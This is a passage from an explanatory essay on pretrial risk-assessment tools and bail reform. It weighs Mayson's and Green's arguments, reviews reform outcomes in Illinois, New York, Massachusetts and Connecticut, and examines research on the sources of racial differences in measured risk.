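Insha Rahman of the Vera Institute told The Appeal that a court that rejects the tools can still have huge racial disparities because its judges have too much discretion, and that a court that adopts them can have the same problems. On this view, what the law allows judges to do matters more than whether they use the tools.

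Published scores can help outsiders see how closely judges follow them. New York City has a tool that predicts whether defendants will return to court. Hell Gate, a local news site, reported on a Data Collaborative for Justice study that compared judges' decisions with the tool's guidance. The study found that judges were not following the guidance and raised concerns about racially skewed release. Without the tool's recommendations, the researchers would have needed their own standard for whom the judges should have released.

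Court data can also show when a tool exaggerates risk. After Cook County's court released figures for late 2017 and 2018, reporters calculated that 99% of the people the PSA had flagged as a high risk for violence and judges had released were not charged with a new violent crime while their cases were pending. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* took this as a sign that the tool overstated danger. Judges had presumably jailed some of the most dangerous people, so the figure for everyone with the flag may be lower. But the public could not have made this criticism of a judge's private hunches. Such criticism depends on courts publishing their data, and it does not by itself get anyone released.

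Cook County also fits poorly with the view that places with a risk tool will not go on to larger reforms. The county adopted the PSA around 2015, and six years later Illinois legislators passed the Pretrial Fairness Act, which made much larger changes. One state cannot show how often this happens, and the law might have come sooner without the tool. But the tool did not prevent larger reform in Illinois, and money bail survived in California after voters rejected a law that included a risk tool.

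## The case for changing what a high risk score leads to

Sandra Mayson agrees with Green that better predictions would not remove the racial disparity, but she would still keep the tools. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues that the disparity comes from prediction itself, whether a formula or a judge does the predicting, and that courts should change how they treat people at high risk. If a high score led to a caseworker instead of jail, it would matter much less that Black defendants get high scores more often.

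### Three repairs that Mayson rejects

Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. A tool predicts arrest from the traits associated with it in past cases, on the assumption that the same pattern will hold in new ones. If police arrested Black people more often in the past cases, for whatever reason, an accurate tool will predict more arrests for them. She examines three popular ways to avoid this and thinks none of them works.

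Some critics want developers to remove race, and everything closely linked to it, from a tool's inputs. Mayson used to be a public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested Black men so often that she could infer almost nothing about a Black client from three past arrests. Three arrests on a white man's record were a bad sign, because police hardly ever arrested white men. A tool that ignores race scores the two men alike. Some developers have found the same problem in their data, and Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests from its model, which lost some accuracy as a result. But dropping one misleading input does not remove the disparity. Any fact that helps predict arrest will be more common in the group with more arrests, so a developer who removed every such fact would have no useful inputs left.

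Others want developers to adjust the results until they are equal across groups. If arrest records exaggerate Black offending, the right adjustment depends on the size of the exaggeration, which nobody knows. Mayson would have the tools predict something closer to the harm courts fear, such as violent crime, instead of arrests. That may be impossible because violence is rare. Pennsylvania's commission concluded that it could not forecast violence accurately enough to give judges the scores. In such a case, Mayson argues, the state should admit that it cannot make the prediction and should not use an easier one to justify coercion.

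If offending differs between the groups, equal results require the tool to rank each person against others of the same race. A judge would then learn from a "high risk" label that a Black defendant ranks high among Black defendants, but not how likely he is to be arrested again. Mayson adds that the loss of accuracy could harm Black communities most.

Mayson argues that the last repair, abandoning the tools, would replace precise predictions with less precise ones. She admits that the evidence for the tools' superiority is "not watertight", and cites a study in which untrained people predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS. This is the weakest of her three arguments, because it assumes that somebody must keep predicting. A legislature can bar courts from jailing anyone for shoplifting, and then no one needs to predict what a shoplifter will do. Mayson's own advice that the law should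 name the risks that matter goes partway towards this, since a law that recognised only serious violence would leave courts with nothing to predict for most defendants.

### Risk without blame

Mayson's argument for change starts from a distinction between risk and blame. A judge who blames a person holds him responsible for something he chose to do, but a risk estimate is a factual claim about what may happen, and "a victim of circumstances may be as risky as a ruthless manipulator." Only blame can justify punishment, and a judge may respond to risk only with a measure that does more good than harm, counting the harm to the defendant.

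American law already supports this approach, since federal judges may detain a defendant only as a last resort, and an offer of help restricts him less than a cell or an ankle monitor. Mayson would therefore have courts ask a high-scoring defendant what he needs to return to court and avoid new charges, such as housing, drug treatment or the return of a suspended driving licence. Courts could also hear cases sooner, leaving all defendants less time to miss a hearing or pick up a new charge.

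A tool's mistakes would do less harm in such a system. In the first invented example, the tool wrongly labelled 24 members of group A high risk. If the label led to a caseworker's phone call instead of jail, they would get a call they did not need rather than lose their liberty. The serious mistake would then be to overlook someone who needed help. COMPAS made that kind of mistake more often with white defendants, so they would have the stronger complaint, though with far less at stake.

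Mayson answers the objection that, because crime has social causes, her argument would also rule out punishment. She replies that punishment expresses condemnation as well as preventing harm, and that this can justify some coercion that prevention alone could not. She also accepts that a few people pose threats that only detention can contain. Green's argument about the perfect tool applies unchanged to that group. Whether it would be wrong to detain them is a moral question, on which Mayson cites Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice.

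The practical difficulty is that courts and police are better at restraining people than at helping them. Mayson's own cautionary example is "focused deterrence", a policing method that offers support to the people most likely to be involved in violence and threatens them with harsher punishment if they offend. The support tends to disappear, and early evidence from Chicago suggested that people there never received it.

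Mayson also describes programmes that did deliver support. A federal court in Philadelphia invites people leaving prison whom a risk tool rates as medium or high risk for violence. Two judges and a team of volunteers help them find work and housing, clear old arrests from their records and deal with traffic fines. Over eleven years, 15% of participants had a new arrest or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. The difference is large, but participants were not randomly assigned, and those who join may be more determined to succeed. Mayson discloses that she volunteered there.

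New York City's Supervised Release programme bears more directly on the bail decision because it takes defendants who would otherwise wait in jail. Staff offer them referrals, court reminders and light check-ins. In the third quarter of 2018, between 85% and 92% of participants came to court, depending on the borough. Such a programme can therefore work at scale, although these figures do not measure how many participants would have come without it.

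### Finding out what lowers risk

A risk tool cannot show which kinds of help work, so someone has to find that out separately. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that a bail decision is an intervention in a person's life as well as a forecast. A judge needs to know what would make a missed hearing or a new arrest less likely, but the methods behind the tools find only what correlates with those events.

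The researchers Prins and Reich give the example of a neighbourhood where heavy policing causes more rearrests and also makes residents resent the police. If a risk assessment includes questions about attitudes, resentment will predict rearrest. A court might then send resentful defendants to therapy, which would change little because the police would still be making the arrests.

Barabas and colleagues propose experiments instead. A court can observe how a defendant does with a service or without it, but not both. If a researcher gives the service to a random half of the defendants, the two halves should otherwise be alike, so the difference between their results estimates the service's effect. Machine learning could still suggest which factors are worth testing. Such experiments are rare, making up only 16% of the evaluations in a large survey of research on American criminal justice programmes,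 partly because people are uneasy about withholding a service from vulnerable defendants. Barabas and colleagues reply that medicine faces the same problem and has developed rules for it.

Experiments can support controlling defendants as well as helping them. Barabas and colleagues cite a Florida study in which defendants on electronic monitoring committed fewer new offences than similar defendants without it. A county could take that as a reason to put ankle monitors on more people. The study matched the two groups on recorded traits, which gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and Mayson considers the evidence for monitoring thin. Even after a convincing trial, the county would still have to decide how much weight to give the burden a monitor places on its wearer.

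Green draws on both works for what he calls the relational and structural responses. The *relational response* aims to make high risk less common among Black people. He cites research in which wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduced crime, and he would also repeal offences that legislatures created to subjugate minorities. The *structural response* aims to reduce the harm that follows from being high risk. Courts would detain fewer people and respond to risk with support, and governments would limit the damage detention does to defendants' cases and jobs.

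Green gives algorithms a supporting role in reform. Several states use them to clear old criminal records, and statistical analysis helped campaigners challenge stop-and-frisk policing. He agrees with Mayson that algorithms could direct help to people at high risk. But Mayson's reform starts with a risk score, while Green starts with the injustice and then asks whether an algorithm could help.

A court can start texting people reminders of their court dates right away. Better schools might lower the risk of people who come to court fifteen years from now, but judges can't order school improvements.

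### What a reminder does to a perfect prediction

Defendants often miss court unintentionally or because of circumstances they can't avoid, according to NAPSA, the professional association for pretrial agencies. Missed court dates are therefore a good test of whether a court can lower a defendant's risk.

Two trials suggest that reminders can reduce missed court dates. In New York City, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah reported in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020) that text messages cut missed dates by 21% among people with summonses for minor offences, and a clearer summons form cut them by 13%. In Santa Clara County, California, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 public defender clients to get reminders or not. Judges issued warrants for missed court dates against 12.1% of the clients who got no reminders and 9.7% of those who did, and the share who went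 to jail fell from 6.6% to 5.2%. These are useful gains for a very cheap service, but about four in five of the warrants would have been issued anyway.

A tool built before a court introduced court-date reminders will not account for their effect, which is the "zombie prediction" described earlier. Suppose the old records show that 30% of defendants with a certain score miss court, and a judge jails anyone whose chance is above 25%. If reminders now cut missed dates by 21%, the true figure for that score is about 24%. The judge will keep jailing everyone with that score, even though their risk is now below her limit. Because jailed defendants can't miss court, the court will have no records of them that would correct the mistake. Developers could find it only by noticing that released defendants with lower scores also do better than the tool predicts.

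A perfect tool correctly predicts whether each person would miss court if released, but the answer depends on what the court provides on release, such as reminders. The table below shows an invented court in which the tool is right in every row.

| What the court provides on release | Black defendants who would miss court, per 1,000 | White defendants who would miss court, per 1,000 | Ratio | Gap |
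|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Text reminders | 240 | 160 | 1.5 | 80 |
| Reminders and a ride to court | 160 | 130 | 1.2 | 30 |

The second row assumes that reminders help both groups equally, and the third assumes that more of the Black defendants lack transport. The court is therefore partly responsible for the base rate that Green attributes to an unequal society. A court that jails 300 Black defendants because a perfect tool predicts they would miss their hearings is jailing 140 people who would have come with text reminders and a ride. It would also have trouble showing, as federal law requires, that no condition of release would be enough to get them to court.

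Support can also widen a disparity. Reminders reach only people with working phones. If reminders reduced missed dates to 270 among the Black defendants and 140 among the white ones, both groups would be better off, but the ratio would rise to 1.9 and the gap to 130. A court that wants to narrow the disparity has to check how much each group benefits.

The same reasoning applies in principle to new arrests, but there is less evidence. Mayson writes that researchers know very little about which measures reduce serious crime by a particular person, and she thinks real support is as promising as electronic monitoring. A judge who fears a shooting next week can be sure that jail will prevent it, but she cannot currently be as sure of any kind of help.

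### Illinois since September 2023

Legislatures can change what a high risk score leads to without waiting for that research, by limiting whom a court may jail before trial. Illinois, which went furthest, has had no money bail since 18 September 2023. Its judges can order detention at the outset only if a prosecutor petitions for it and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no lesser restriction would be enough.

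In the law's first year, 9% of defendants were still in jail three days after arrest, down from about 33% before it, the Daily Herald reported from a study by Loyola University Chicago. Among people whose charges still allowed detention, the share fell from 61% to 33%. Researchers found no change in the rate at which defendants missed court, according to *A year after end of cash bail* (Hancock, 2024). Crime also fell, but *The PFA at One Year* (Griffin, 2024) cautions that it might have fallen further without the law.

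Jail populations dropped by much less, 14% in Cook and other urban counties and 25% in rural ones. The average number of people in a jail equals the number admitted each day multiplied by the average length of stay, so people who stay briefly add little to it. If a county admits ten people a day, five for 5 days and five for 55 days, its jail holds 300 people. If a new law releases the first five at once, admissions halve, but the jail still holds 275.

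The pretrial jail population then rose again. Olson and colleagues found that by July 2025 it was still lower than before the law statewide, but higher in Cook, Lake and Kane counties. Practitioners told them that more people were in jail for breaking their conditions of release, which the law makes much easier to punish than the original charge. A judge can jail someone for up to 30 days for a missed hearing. In some cases the judge can also revoke release, even if neither the original charge nor the violation would have allowed detention at the start.

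Detention also depends on what prosecutors choose to request. In the first year, Griffin reported, prosecutors sought detention in 15% of eligible cases in one county and 95% in another. Eileen O'Neill Burke became Cook County State's Attorney in December 2024. In her first calendar year, her office sought detention in more than half of common gun possession cases, more than double the rate in her predecessor's last year, according to The Chicago Reporter's *Illinois ended cash bail*. In the first quarter of 2026, the county's jail held more than 5,800 people on an average day, more than before the law.

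The same article reports that the pretrial detention of Black men aged 18 to 40 on charges of unlawful gun possession in Chicago has risen by 60% since the law took effect, and that nearly four in five of the people arrested there for gun possession between 2021 and March 2026 were Black. It also reports that Black arrestees in Cook County wait more than 70 days in jail, compared with 47 days for white arrestees. Different charges might explain part of that difference, and the figures do not measure the racial gap across the whole jail before and after the reform. They do show that a prosecutor's policy on one kind of charge can produce a large disparity regardless of the risk scores, which Cook County's judges still receive.

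Volunteers for the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice, which campaigned for the law, watched 167 detention hearings in Chicago in the spring of 2025. The Coalition to End Money Bond (2026) reported that 96% of the people whom prosecutors sought to jail were Black or Latino, and that judges granted 74% of the petitions. Miller (2026) noted in *Isabel's afternoon roundup* that the prosecutors' own data put the grant rate at about 64% for all of 2025. By either figure, judges grant most petitions, so much of the outcome depends on the prosecutors' decision to file one.

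An earlier change in Cook County had better racial results. It encouraged judges to release people on an "I-Bond", a promise to return that requires no money up front. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice* reported that the share of Black defendants who received one rose from 24.8% to 56.1%, and the share of white defendants from 26.1% to 53.6%. The MacArthur Foundation's *Cook County bail reform had no effect on new criminal activity* reported that the share of released defendants who missed a hearing rose from 17% to 20%, while the share with a new criminal case stayed at 17% and the share with a violent one at 3%. Judges applied the same change to both groups at the first hearing, and Black defendants were no longer less likely than white defendants to receive an I-Bond.

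Illinois also shows how easily support can turn into control. By July 2025, the number of people in jail or under pretrial supervision was 17% higher than before the law. In rural counties, the number under supervision had risen by 138%. Olson and colleagues attribute much of this growth to a new state office that began offering supervision in places that had none, and less to the law itself. A supervising officer can remind defendants of their court dates and find them treatment, but can also report them for breaking a condition, which can lead to jail under Illinois's rules.

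After three years, both sides said the record supported them. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) emphasised that fewer people were in jail before trial across the state than in 2023. Tabor and Kapoor's *Three things to know three years later* (2026), written for the think tank Illinois Policy, emphasised that new charges had increased in Cook County while crime was falling nationally. Both claims can be true, but the number of charges depends on police and prosecutors as well as on crime, and the county had changed its prosecutor in the meantime.

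### New York's fifty months

New York's 2020 reform ended money bail for most lesser charges, which left judges less discretion. That makes it the best test of what happens when the state releases people whom judges might have held.

The Data Collaborative for Justice, a research centre at John Jay College, followed people released under New York's bail reform for 50 months and compared them with people who had been jailed outright or had bail set under the old law. In New York City, the people released under the reform had significantly lower rearrest rates in every category of charge, according to Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, a newsletter of the Pretrial Justice Institute. Across the state, ending bail reduced rearrest among people with no recent criminal history. The centre's earlier two-year study had found that people with substantial recent records were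 rearrested more often after the reform.

The two groups came to court at different times, and the second lived through the pandemic, which changed both crime and policing. Even so, the result fits the research described earlier on detention and later offending. It also fits the Brennan Center's reading of the best causal studies of single jurisdictions, which find little if any rise in crime after bail reform. The difference by criminal record partly supports the defenders of risk assessment, because a rule based on the charge alone also releases people with long records, whom a risk score would identify.

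The law reduced racial disparities less in cases where judges kept their discretion. In violent felony cases, judges continued to release white defendants on recognizance more often than Black defendants, although the city's tool recommended release at similar rates for both groups.

New York judges may still consider only the risk of flight. According to the Davis Vanguard, a report from the same research centre found that this risk ranged from 5% for impaired driving to 28% for petty theft. The reform generally rules out bail for petty theft, so reminders and practical help are among the few tools New York courts have left for the defendants most likely to miss a court date.

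### Massachusetts and Connecticut

Massachusetts changed less. In 2017 its highest court told judges to consider what a defendant could afford before setting cash bail, and the legislature passed a wider reform act in 2018. *Understanding Racial Disparities in the Massachusetts Pretrial System*, by Naples-Mitchell, Mirza and Jorgensen, tracks the jail population from 2017 to the end of 2023. Over that period, the number of white people in pretrial detention fell by 40% and the number of Black people fell by about 3%, while the number of Hispanic people rose by about 5.5%.

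Both the ratio and the gap between Black and white detention rates grew, though the two measures often move in opposite directions. If the size of each group in the state stayed the same, a 3% fall in the number of Black people detained and a 40% fall for white people multiply the ratio by about 1.6. They also widen the gap, unless the Black rate began at least roughly thirteen times as high as the white rate. The reform left Black people slightly better off, in that fewer were jailed, but nearly all of its benefit went to white defendants.

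The Harvard researchers call their evidence "suggestive" and told the Harvard Kennedy School that some of the decline may reflect a falling number of criminal cases. They looked for an explanation in cash bail and in prosecutors' requests to hold people as dangerous, and found racial disparities in both after allowing for the severity of the charges. The state does not publish data on other common reasons for detention, such as outstanding warrants and probation holds. Crime fell in Massachusetts over the period, but that does not show how the additional people released behaved. The likeliest lesson is that reforming one route into jail leaves the others open, and more Black and Hispanic defendants may be held through those.

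Connecticut's 2017 reform did little to reduce the number of people held before trial. It ended cash bail for misdemeanours, except in domestic violence cases and for defendants who seemed likely to flee, threaten others or obstruct the case. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reported Vera Institute findings that the state held just under 4,000 people before trial in an average month of 2016, about 3,600 in 2019 and 3,500 in June 2026.

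Vera's researchers pointed to two causes. The median bail in Connecticut is $50,000, ten times the $5,000 they found in other states, and 62% of pretrial detainees stay for more than a month. They suggested extending release to people facing lower-level felony charges, since the misdemeanour cases that the law covered never accounted for most of the jail population. They also found that the average daily number of people booked for failing to appear rose from 180 in 2019 to 311 in 2026. Many of those people had missed a court date in a misdemeanour case, which reminders might have prevented.

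The total does not directly measure the racial gap, which could have widened or narrowed even though the total changed so little. The small change also means that the reform released few people who would otherwise have stayed in jail, so Connecticut offers little evidence on rearrest.

### The case for going back

Opponents of these reforms think the state should hold more people before trial. On 25 August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against cashless bail, on the premise that such policies send dangerous people back to the streets. The order directed the attorney general to list the states and localities that had largely ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and directed federal agencies to identify funds they could withhold from those places. The charge is serious, but cash bail is a poor remedy because it lets dangerous defendants go free if they can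 pay and holds others who pose little danger but can't.

North Carolina changed its pretrial release law in response to a single killing. In August 2025, a man with schizophrenia and a long history with the police fatally stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee, on a train in Charlotte. Months earlier, he had been charged with misusing the emergency number, and a magistrate had released him on a written promise to return to court. Within weeks of the killing, legislators introduced Iryna's Law, which Shang says ended release on recognizance and added to the charges that carry a presumption against release. Both houses passed it quickly and the governor signed it.

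The case is hard for reformers because the charge was minor, so the rules in Illinois and New York would also have required the man's release. Reformers usually reply with averages. *Freedom, Then the Press, Volume II*, a page from the advocacy group FWD.us, quotes a newspaper analysis of nearly 100,000 cases in which New York's new law led to release. In 98% of them, the defendant was not rearrested for a violent felony while the case was pending. The remaining 2% is almost 2,000 cases. Some of those defendants would probably have been released and rearrested under the old law too, but a voter who reads about one victim cannot see the people whom jail would have harmed.

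But presumptions against release have a weak record. The federal one tracks risk poorly, as described earlier. After Virginia removed its own, release rates rose with minimal effect on missed court dates, according to *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2024). Under Mayson's approach, the question about the man in Charlotte would instead have been whether anyone could have treated his illness after his earlier arrests. Iryna's Law funds a study of mental health and the criminal justice system, but it does not directly fund treatment.

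## Where racial differences in measured risk come from

Green's argument about the perfect tool depends on Black defendants really having a higher base rate than white defendants, and on oppression having produced the difference. A gap in risk scores proves neither. Police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, which is one form of measurement bias. Poverty and segregation may lead to more offending. Jail may also lead to job loss, or to convictions that raise a person's next score. These can all happen at once, but not all of them support Green's conclusion.

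### How far the scores differ

Virginia's own tool, the VPRAI, uses the current charge, criminal history, employment and drug use. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) studied 1,990 people whom police in Prince William County arrested between 2016 and 2019 on misdemeanour, drink-driving or firearm charges. About half were Black and half were white.

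| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended detention | 19.1% | 7.0% |
| Earlier arrests for violence (average) | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| Earlier missed court dates (average) | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Unemployed | 35.3% | 28.6% |
| History of drug abuse | 44.4% | 34.4% |

The tool recommended detention 2.7 times as often for Black defendants, a larger ratio than for any single fact in the table. This tends to happen when a tool adds up several such facts and picks out the highest totals, because a moderate difference in averages becomes a large one among the few people who score highest. The table does not show why the facts differ. More arrests for violence could reflect more violence, more policing or both.

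### What detained defendants would have done

Courts have outcomes only for the defendants they release, so comparing those outcomes by race can mislead. If judges detain a larger share of Black defendants, they may detain more of the risky ones, and the Black defendants they release will then look safer than Black defendants overall.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated the base rate using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they compared strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants. A judge who released everybody would reveal the base rate directly. No judge did, so they inferred it from the pattern across stricter and more lenient judges.

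Suppose that when judges release 70% of Black defendants, 38% of those released miss court or are arrested again. The figure is 40% for judges who release 80% and 42% for judges who release 90%, because more lenient judges also release riskier people. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives a base rate of 44% for Black defendants.

Arnold and colleagues estimated that 43.6% of Black defendants and 34.6% of white defendants would miss court or have a new arrest if released. The gap is 9 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points among the people judges released. For each race, the method has to extend a trend beyond the most lenient judges, but three ways of extending it gave broadly similar results. The method does not assume that detained defendants would behave like released defendants with similar records, as Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation did when it filled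 in missing outcomes.

On these estimates, a perfect tool that detained everyone who would miss court or have a new arrest would jail about 44% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. Arnold and colleagues also built an ordinary machine-learning tool that did not use race, and set it to release 73% of defendants, as the city's judges did. It recommended release about 10 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants, and about 8 points more often when comparing defendants who would have behaved the same way. A perfect tool would remove that 8-point gap, but it would still detain Black defendants 9 points more often because their estimated rate of missing court or having a new arrest is higher.

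Hochstedler Webb and colleagues had no record of what defendants in their Virginia data did after release. They treated the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect measures of that behavior and used a statistical model to infer it. Their conclusions about base rates therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions, which cannot be tested against the county's records.

The New York estimates are good evidence that recorded outcomes differ by race, but a recorded arrest depends on the police as well as the person arrested.

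### Drug arrests and drug use

The case for measurement bias is strongest for drugs. Black and white people use marijuana at about the same rate, Mayson notes, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. The same seems to be true of drug arrests in general. Some studies of college students find that white and Hispanic students use illegal drugs more than Black students do. Mayson also cites research in three cities that found large racial differences in young people's contact with the police, even after accounting for the offending they reported.

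Unequal arrests distort risk scores in two ways. Suppose two men smoke marijuana equally often and police arrest only one of them. If police arrest him again while that case is open, the PSA adds 3 points to his new-arrest score for the pending charge. If the court releases him and police catch him smoking, he also counts as a new arrest in the data that developers use to build the next tool. The other man, who did the same things, counts as a success. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite work in which errors in only 4% to 7% of arrest data were enough to produce statistically significant bias against Black defendants in COMPAS.

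Unequal police attention does not always prove unequal treatment, however. *Neighborhood Police Encounters, Health, And Violence In A Southern City* reports that stop-and-frisk encounters in New Orleans were more than three times as frequent for Black adults as for white adults. The neighbourhoods with more Black residents also had more violent crime, so the difference may partly reflect police responding to more crime there. Researchers need a measure of conduct that does not come from the police, and such a measure exists for violence.

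### Violence, according to its victims

Every year the federal government surveys a large sample of households about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compares victims' descriptions of their attackers in this survey with the people police arrested. The table below gives its figures for rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The last column compares the two groups' shares of offenders or arrests, each divided by the group's share of the population.

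| Serious violence other than murder, 2018 | Black | White | Black rate relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 12.5% | 60.4% | – |
| Share of offenders victims described | 35.9% | 43.8% | 4.0 |
| Share of offenders in incidents police heard about | 42.8% | 40.9% | 5.1 |
| Share of people police arrested | 36.1% | 38.7% | 4.5 |

For serious violence, Black people make up almost the same share of the offenders victims describe as of the people police arrest, and Beck found no statistically significant difference between the two shares for either race. If biased arrests explained the racial difference, the Black share among the offenders victims describe would be much lower. When Beck added simple assault, white people made up 52% of the offenders victims described but 46% of arrests. Among incidents the police heard about, the white share of offenders was 48%, close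 to the share of arrests. For less serious violence, then, part of the difference seems to arise before an arrest, when people decide whether to call the police.

The survey relies on what victims noticed, and in 14% of incidents they did not give the attacker's race or ethnicity. It is a poor check on arrests of Hispanic people because victims often do not know an attacker's ethnicity. It also cannot cover murder, but death records can. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, a federal count for 2021, reports the highest homicide rates among Black people and among American Indian and Alaska Native people. These rates count victims, not offenders, but most killings involve a victim and an offender of the same race.

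Victim surveys describe the whole population, whereas the base rate that matters to a court is the rate of reoffending among people police have already arrested. If police arrested Black people on weaker evidence, the Black defendants before a judge would include more people who pose no danger. As a group, they might then reoffend no more often than white defendants, even if violence is more common in the Black population. Victim surveys cannot rule this out because they do not follow released defendants, but they do make it hard to believe that police bias explains the whole difference in serious violence.

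### When a violent crime leads to no arrest

Arrest records can also undercount violence by Black offenders more than violence by white offenders, so their errors do not always count against Black defendants. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each involving one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was largest for robbery (36% for white offenders and 19% for Black offenders) and small for rape and murder.

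Most of the difference in arrest rates between Black and white offenders came from where people lived. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of the incidents. In the Nashville area, 57% were Black, and police made an arrest in 54%. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into lesser crimes with Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Their data cannot show which matters more. They also tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race by controlling for the details of each crime, but the estimate changed size and direction depending on which incidents they included, so they draw no conclusion about that effect. Some police agencies may also leave out incidents that led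 to no arrest, which would make their arrest rates look higher than they are.

The share of offenses that lead to arrest varies so much between places that a new arrest is a poor measure of offending. Suppose 20 of every 100 released defendants in both Memphis and Nashville commit a simple assault. At the rates above, police would arrest about 5 of the 20 in Memphis and about 11 in Nashville. A tool built from these arrests would rate the Memphis defendants about half as risky as the Nashville defendants, although their risk is the same.

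Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argued that arrest records exaggerate the racial difference in offending. They are probably right about drug offenses, but the records may understate the difference for assault and robbery. A tool that predicts any new arrest combines the two errors. Nobody knows which is larger, so the errors may not cancel out, and a better measure of crime might not shrink the racial gap in measured risk.

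### Neighbourhoods and families

Sampson, Morenoff and Raudenbush (2005), in *Social anatomy of racial and ethnic disparities in violence*, measured violence by asking young people what they had done, without relying on police records. They interviewed 2,974 participants in 180 Chicago neighbourhoods up to three times between 1995 and 2002. Participants were aged 9 to 25 over the three interviews, according to *Adolescents, Neighborhoods, and Violence* (2007), the National Institute of Justice's summary of the research. The questions covered eight kinds of violence in the past year, from hitting someone outside the home to using a weapon to rob someone, and the researchers gave more weight to the more serious kinds. A separate survey of 8,782 residents measured conditions in each neighbourhood.

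Sampson and colleagues found that the young Black people in their study had 85% higher odds of violence than the young white people. If 20% of the white participants had been violent, about 32% of the Black participants would have been. Neighbourhood conditions, whether the parents were married, and how recently the family had immigrated accounted for over 60% of the gap. Among participants who were similar in these three respects, Black participants had odds perhaps 30% higher than white participants.

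Neighbourhood conditions mattered most, accounting for about 30% of the racial gap in youth violence, according to the National Institute of Justice. Young people reported less violence where more residents were immigrants or had professional or managerial jobs, and more where adults were cynical about the law. After accounting for these conditions, the neighbourhood's racial make-up made no difference. Impulsive young people and weak readers were more violent, but this explained little of the racial gap that remained after accounting for family structure and immigrant generation.

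This is good evidence against the idea that the difference is inherent, but it does not show that oppression produced all of it. Part of the explained gap arises because children of immigrant families were less violent, and Black participants were the least likely to come from such families. Lacking that protection is not obviously an injustice. Family structure could reflect discrimination in jobs and housing, the effects of imprisonment or neither. Neighbourhood, which accounts for about half of what the three factors explain, supports Green most directly, but the researchers could not assign families to neighbourhoods at random, so some of the effect may come from the families themselves. The sample was also drawn from young people in general, not defendants, and most of the violence was minor. About 20% of participants reported hitting someone, but only 0.3% reported robbery or purse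 snatching.

Later research tests a wider claim called "racial invariance". Sampson et al. (2018) define it as the view that the racial gap in violent crime comes from the very different places where Black and white people live, and that concentrated disadvantage predicts crime similarly for both. Researchers can test this by comparing equally poor Black and white neighbourhoods, but segregation may leave few white neighbourhoods as poor as the poorest Black ones. Comparing equally poor households is easier. Beck cites an earlier federal analysis, covering 2008 to 2012, which found no significant difference between Black and white people's rates of violent victimisation at any level of poverty. This finding concerns victims rather than offenders, but it fits the view that violence results from living conditions.

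Green also needs historical evidence to link poor neighbourhoods to oppression. In the 1930s a federal agency marked many Black neighbourhoods on maps as bad places to lend money for homes, a practice known as redlining. *Redlining, reinvestment, and racial segregation*, a study of gun violence in Chicago, describes how redlining deepened segregation and, with later housing policies, stripped poor communities of wealth. In 2023 a Chicagoan's chance of being a victim of gun violence was 1 in 915. In Fuller Park, a poor community of colour, it was 1 in 79, while Beverly, a wealthy and mostly white area, had no shootings. These figures cannot show how much of the violence redlining caused, because neighbourhoods differ in many other ways.

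### What jail adds

The justice system can also raise the risk that it later measures. In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) compared defendants who happened to come before stricter bail judges with those who came before more lenient ones. This is fairer than comparing detained defendants with released ones, because judges detain people they consider risky, who might offend more anyway. That problem may affect some of the many studies cited by Bechtel and her co-authors in *Federal Probation* that found detained defendants committed more crime later.

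Detention reduced missed court dates and crime before trial, but Dobbie and colleagues detected no effect on future crime overall, apparently because an increase in later offending offset the crimes that jail had prevented. Detention also made conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. Dobbie and Yang (2021) estimate that detention made people nearly 10 percentage points less likely to have a job. These results apply to defendants about whom judges disagree, not to those whom nearly every judge would detain or release.

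If courts detain Black defendants more often, the effects of detention fall more heavily on them, but a single round of detention adds little to the racial gap. In the New York data, judges detained 30.5% of Black defendants and 23.3% of white ones, a difference of about 7 points. If detention lowered the employment rate of detained people in both groups by 10 points, the overall rate would fall by only about 0.7 points more for Black defendants than for white ones. Similarly, if detention raised every detained person's chance of a new offence by 10 points, it would widen the gap in base rates by about 0.7 points, compared with the 9-point gap that Arnold and colleagues estimated.

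The effect could still build up over many arrests and across generations. A child whose father lost his job after a month in jail may be worse off years later, but the studies of individual judges do not measure that. Sampson and Lauritsen's older review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Crime and Criminal Justice*, found little evidence of systematic, overt bias in the courts. They thought discrimination worked indirectly, as early disadvantages grew over time, and that the drug war of the 1980s and 1990s made matters worse.

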